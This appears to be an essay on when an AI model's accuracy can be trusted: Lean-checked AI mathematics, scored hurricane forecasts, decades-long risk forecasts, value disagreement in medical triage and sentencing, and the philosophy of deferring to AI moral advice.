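A Houston teacher could not check her score without the software that had produced it, but some answers are easier to check. If a computer reports that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can confirm it by multiplying the two numbers, without inspecting the computer or knowing how often it is right. If a computer recommends eight years in prison, no calculation can confirm that eight is right, because people disagree about what prison sentences are for. How much a model's accuracy proves therefore depends on whether anyone can check its answers and whether people agree on what makes an answer right.

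### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can now check some very long proofs almost as mechanically as a multiplication. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can follow it. The check works roughly like this:

1. Someone writes the theorem in Lean, including a definition of every term in it.
2. A person or an AI model writes a proof in Lean.
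3. A small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic.
4. Someone confirms that the proof contains no extra assumptions and no "sorry", Lean's keyword for a step that the writer has left unproved.

If the proof passes, the theorem as written in Lean is true (unless the kernel itself has a fault), whatever produced the proof.

Even a very inaccurate model can be useful if its answers are easy to check. Google DeepMind recently tried an AI system on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *LeanMarathon* (2026), people marked 200 of its candidate solutions and found only 13 (6.5%) "meaningfully correct". That success rate would be unacceptable in a doctor, but a mathematician who could easily and reliably check every solution would end up with 13 correct solutions and no false ones.

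In October 2026, OpenAI published more AI-written mathematics than anyone could quickly check. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof.

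The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one had a sign error and the other two depended on it. It also revised another 14. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says outside experts found them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most worried about the proofs without a Lean check.

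For those results, somebody has to read the proof. A mathematician can judge a proof without knowing how the model found it, so this doesn't require inspecting the model. But reading is slow, and few people are qualified to do it. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in his own field and considered seven significant, only one of which had a Lean proof. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a paper so hard to follow that a mathematician said he would have put it "straight into the bin" as a journal editor.

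Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Knowing about these failures helps a reader estimate how likely an unchecked proof is to be right, and so decide whether to spend a month on it. She doesn't need this information if the proof has been checked in Lean.

### What the check leaves open

Lean checks the theorem that someone wrote in Lean, which may not be the one they meant to write. *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (2025) gives an example involving an Erdős conjecture about arithmetic that wraps round after some number v, as the hours on a clock do after 12. A Lean version accidentally allowed v to be 0, in which case nothing wraps round, so a proof of that version could pass the check without answering Erdős's question. ChatGPT wrote the paper's Lean proof, but the human authors carefully checked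 the statement themselves and proved several extra facts to test whether it meant what they intended.

Sometimes the original question is vague. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts how the AI system Aristotle produced a proof before anyone was sure which version of the problem Erdős had intended. Mathematicians considered the problem solved only after a second proof two days later. In the DeepMind project, about 50 of the 200 solutions were technically correct but answered a misreading of the question. Lean would have accepted those solutions if someone had written the misreading into the formal statement. Still, a theorem's statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so people have far less to check when the proof is verified in Lean.

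A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give an example from school algebra. They gave a chatbot a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true, but the proof used the wrong factors, (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked the chatbot to put the proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the Lean proof passed even though the written proof was wrong.

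Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's most famous result. In September 2026, the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, and released a Lean proof with the paper. At one step in the paper, OpenAI claims that four additional derivatives (rates of change) are enough to control a certain quantity, but the Lean code uses five and a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean check therefore gives no assurance that the paper is right, though they don't claim it is wrong. They also argue that no computer program could resolve every ambiguity in ordinary mathematical writing. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

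Mismatches between a written proof and its formal version can be helpful. In *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), ChatGPT drafted a proof and Aristotle put it into Lean. The authors later noticed a gap in the draft and could not understand how the Lean proof had passed. When they translated the Lean proof back into ordinary language, they found that Aristotle had repaired the gap. Formal checking can also find what other reviews miss. For *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), the author had several AI systems review his arguments independently, but none found the gaps that came to light on the second day of putting the paper into Lean.

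How much these mismatches matter depends on what people want from a proof. Someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean version. But mathematicians also want ideas they can use elsewhere. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), several say they believe the Navier–Stokes proof is correct but have learned very little from its 166 pages. They need someone to rewrite the proof for human readers. A complete account of the model's internal calculations probably wouldn't help them much.

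People can check an answer only if they can see it. In late October, OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, but kept its 1,147 pages private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until the proof is released, everyone else has to take the claim on trust, even though mathematics is the subject in which answers are easiest to check.

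### Forecasts that people can score within days

Nobody can check a weather forecast before the weather arrives, so a forecaster has to rely on a model's record, which grows quickly. The US National Hurricane Center issues a new forecast for each storm every six hours, predicting its position and strength up to five days ahead, and later compares every forecast with what the storm did.

It also compares the forecasts with a simple formula based on the storm's recent movement and the behaviour of past storms. The improvement on this formula is called skill:

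skill = 100 × (formula's error − forecast's error) / formula's error.

If the formula misses by 100 miles and the forecast by 40, the forecast has a skill of 60%. A difficult season increases both errors, so skill is a fairer measure than error alone.

Traditional weather models calculate how heat, moisture and wind will move by solving equations from physics. Learned models, which are opaque, find patterns in decades of past weather. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began regularly running its own learned model alongside its physics-based one. It reported that the learned model outperformed the physics-based one by up to 20% on many measures, including hurricane tracks, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

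The American forecasters began using learned models the same year. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues report the 2025 results in *Forecast Verification Report* (2026). In the Atlantic, Google DeepMind's model predicted storms' tracks slightly better than the official forecast up to three days ahead, and in the eastern Pacific it excelled from two to five days ahead. The best-known American physics-based model was among the worst in the Atlantic. According to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), DeepMind's model also predicted storm strength best for most forecast periods, and the official forecast came second. But the official forecasters were better than the models at predicting sudden strengthening, which is especially dangerous near land.

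The gap in track accuracy then grew. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that by 6 September 2026, DeepMind's model was beating the official five-day track forecasts by as much as 30%. The official five-day forecast for the Atlantic was off by an average of 162 nautical miles in 2025, so a 30% cut would be nearly 50 nautical miles. The model did only about as well as the official forecast at predicting storm strength, where the best performer was a method that combines several models and corrects their known biases.

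The European centre's learned model predicted tracks well but strength very badly, with negative skill, meaning that it did worse than the simple formula. In August 2026 the centre introduced a correction that cut the error to a third when tried on 2025's storms. Forecasters could learn from the scores alone to trust the model about where a storm would go but not about how strong it would be, so for this purpose quick feedback served them as well as inspection could have.

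Forecasters still make the decisions, though. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that in 2026 the hurricane centre added DeepMind's model to some of the combined forecasts that its specialists consult. The specialists still decide which models suit a particular storm. *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) describes how, when Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica in October 2025, DeepMind's model made them unusually confident that the storm would strengthen rapidly. They predicted that Melissa would reach category 5, the highest, while it was still a category 1. The centre's science officer nevertheless told Freedman that results over a whole season matter more than success with one storm.

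The specialists already see the model's forecasts, so the official forecast shows how well experts do with a good model's advice. The result seems to match the advice experiments, in which experts often did worse than the better model alone. But forecasters give up some accuracy on purpose. A model's predicted track can swing back and forth every six hours, and a city can't keep starting and cancelling an evacuation, so forecasters change the official track gradually.

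Even when everyone agrees on how to measure error, the forecast with the lowest average error may not be the one people need. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had much lower average errors than the official forecast, but its predictions kept shifting. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the hurricane centre who analysed the data, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner and more steadily.

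### Forecasts that take decades to score

A model can have an excellent record on ordinary weather and fail on the storms that matter most. In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues trained a weather model on data from which they had removed every hurricane stronger than category 2. When they tested it on category 5 storms, it consistently underestimated their strength. Testing it on a season without extreme storms would not have revealed this fault. The model did better when its training data included strong storms from another ocean, so learned models can sometimes generalize to new places.

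For rarer events, even a long record may provide little evidence about which model is right. Suppose one model gives a city a 1% chance of a catastrophic flood each year, and another gives it 2%. The chance of 50 years without such a flood is 61% if the first model is right and 36% if the second is. Fifty years without one would therefore favour the first model only slightly, although the city should expect twice as much damage if the second is right.

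Forecasts about the distant future have the same problem even when the event isn't rare. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and generalists to estimate the chances of various political changes over periods of up to 25 years. In 2023, he and his colleagues reported that the specialists had been better at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. Someone deciding in 1997 whether to trust the specialists' 25-year forecasts about borders would have had to wait until 2022 to check them.

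A good record on short-term questions may not help either. In a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record on short-term questions, put it at 1%. When the Institute later scored the short-term questions, it found little relationship between participants' accuracy and their estimates of extinction risk.

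Developers can instead test a model on past events, but a language model's training data may already include the outcomes. If a model "predicts" the 2008 financial crisis from data up to 2006, it could be drawing on accounts of the crisis in its training data. Developers can avoid this by training a model only on text written before the events, but the past may still differ from the world the model has to predict.

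People therefore have to judge these forecasts largely by the reasoning behind them. Engineers estimate the risk of a nuclear accident from the failure rates of individual parts, which fail often enough to measure. If a reactor has two backup generators and each fails to start once in 100 attempts, both will fail once in 10,000, as long as the failures are unrelated. A critic can check the first figure against test records and question the assumption that the failures are unrelated. That assumption was wrong at Fukushima in 2011, when one tsunami knocked out nearly all the backup generators. If an opaque model gave only the figure "1 in 10,000", the critic would have no reasoning to examine, and decades might pass before anyone had evidence that the figure was wrong.

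An expert who relies on intuition has as short a record on such events as the model does, so if neither estimate can be explained, there is little reason to trust either. There is also no evidence that the model is more accurate than the expert on these events.

### When people disagree about what would be right

More data would eventually show which flood model was better. It would not show which patient a hospital should treat first. Suppose two patients need the last intensive care bed, and a model predicts their chances perfectly:

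| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival without the bed | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of survival with the bed | 90% | 50% |
| Further years of life if they survive | 50 | 12 |

The hospital should give the bed to the older patient if it wants to help whoever is in more danger, and to the younger one if it wants the bed to go to whoever is more likely to survive with it. To save the most lives on average, it should choose the older patient, because the bed raises her chance of survival by 40 percentage points and the younger patient's by only 30. To save the most years of life, it should choose the younger patient, who gains an average of 15 years (0.3 × 50), compared with 4.8 (0.4 × 12) for the older patient.

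A model that simply named the patient who should get an organ would still depend on someone's choice of what to maximise. Since 2018, for example, Britain's health service has offered many donated livers according to a score that compares each patient's expected survival over the next five years with and without a transplant. The score ignores years of life after the fifth, so it favours older patients more than a score that counted every year would. Even if the survival predictions were perfect, people would still disagree about the five-year limit.

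In sentencing, people disagree about the purpose of punishment. Some think a sentence should protect the public by keeping dangerous people in prison. Others think it should discourage crime, reform the offender or give him what he deserves. A prediction of rearrest is directly relevant to the first aim but has almost no bearing on what someone deserves for a crime he has already committed. So even if sentencing data had none of the missing outcomes that complicate bail data, a model's predictions would help with only part of a judge's decision.

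The aims of sentencing can also conflict. Young offenders are more likely to be rearrested, which would justify longer sentences if only public safety mattered. But courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency, because young people are less mature and so less to blame. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied what happened when Virginia gave its judges risk scores. The judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores, but were systematically lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk.

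If the only measure is rearrest, this leniency looks like a series of mistakes. Stevenson and Doleac point out that the judges may have had another aim, so earlier studies may have overestimated how often judges predict badly. That would weaken some of the evidence that models outperform judges. The citizens' jurors who put accuracy first in medicine but not in criminal justice may have done so because medical decisions more often have an agreed right answer.

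Even when people disagree about values, some decisions are better than others. Almost everyone agrees that a judge shouldn't impose a longer sentence because a defendant is Black. Auditors can test whether a model does this, and whether it recommends similar sentences for similar crimes. These tests can rule out some bad models, but many models built for different aims would pass them.

Developers could try to get round the disagreement by treating people's own judgements as the correct answers. In 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI trained a model called Delphi on about 1.7 million of people's moral judgements. Other people who reviewed its answers agreed with about 92% of them. Delphi therefore predicted people's moral opinions fairly well, but the 92% would measure its moral accuracy only if the reviewers were right.

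### Taking moral claims on trust

Many philosophers find it odd to accept a moral claim the way most people accept a forecast of rain, without asking why. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills imagines Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has realised that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. Eleanor knows that the friend is reliable, so she believes her.

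Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but argues that Eleanor lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why something is wrong and to work out what follows in similar cases. Eleanor can't tell from her friend's verdict whether she should also stop wearing leather. Nor can she justify her choice to others, or stop eating meat for the reasons that make it wrong. Hills therefore thinks people usually have good reason to work moral questions out for themselves. On this view, even a model that was always right about morality could not give Eleanor everything she needed. She could still ask it for advice, as long as she weighed its arguments herself.

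This objection is more persuasive for decisions about how a person should live than for a hospital's decisions. A patient who needs the last bed may care more that the hospital makes the right decision than that its doctors understand why it is right. Sarah McGrath raises a problem that applies to both kinds of decision.

In *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), McGrath asks why deferring about morality should seem odd if there are moral facts that some people know better than others. In a later paper, she suggests that part of the answer is how we identify experts. To find out whether someone is reliable, we need to compare their answers with the truth, and we need to learn the truth without relying on them. We can check a weather forecaster's predictions by observing the weather, but we can check a moral adviser's judgements only against other moral judgements, which may also be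 wrong.

David Enoch defended moral deference in 2014 with an argument much like the one for using a more accurate model. Suppose a man notices that he keeps supporting wars that he later condemns, while a friend judges them correctly from the start. When the next war begins, relying on his own judgement puts other people at greater risk of injustice, so Enoch thinks he should defer to his friend. The argument is strong if the friend is more reliable. But the man's evidence for this is that he later agreed with her, so he is still using his own judgement as the check. If he had become more warlike with age, he would have concluded by the same method that he should ignore her.

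Someone could use that method with an AI model by noticing that she often comes to agree with it after first disagreeing. She would have to make sure that the model hadn't simply persuaded her, since its arguments might change her mind whether or not they were good.

People do find AI moral advice impressive. For *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o write advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. On average, about 900 Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

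Here "correct" means only that the participants thought the advice was correct. Dillion and colleagues had no answer key and said explicitly that they were measuring perceived expertise. Fluent, considerate writing could raise the ratings without making the advice better, and so could telling readers what they already believed. Many white Southerners in 1850 would have rated a defence of slavery as good moral advice.

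Another experiment suggests that people's agreement with a model may be weak evidence that the model is right. In 2023, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five, and received answers both for and against. They showed one answer to each of several hundred Americans and then asked for their own opinion. People tended to move towards whichever answer they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. The two answers contradicted each other, so at least one group had moved towards a wrong one. Most participants said they would have reached the same judgement without the advice.
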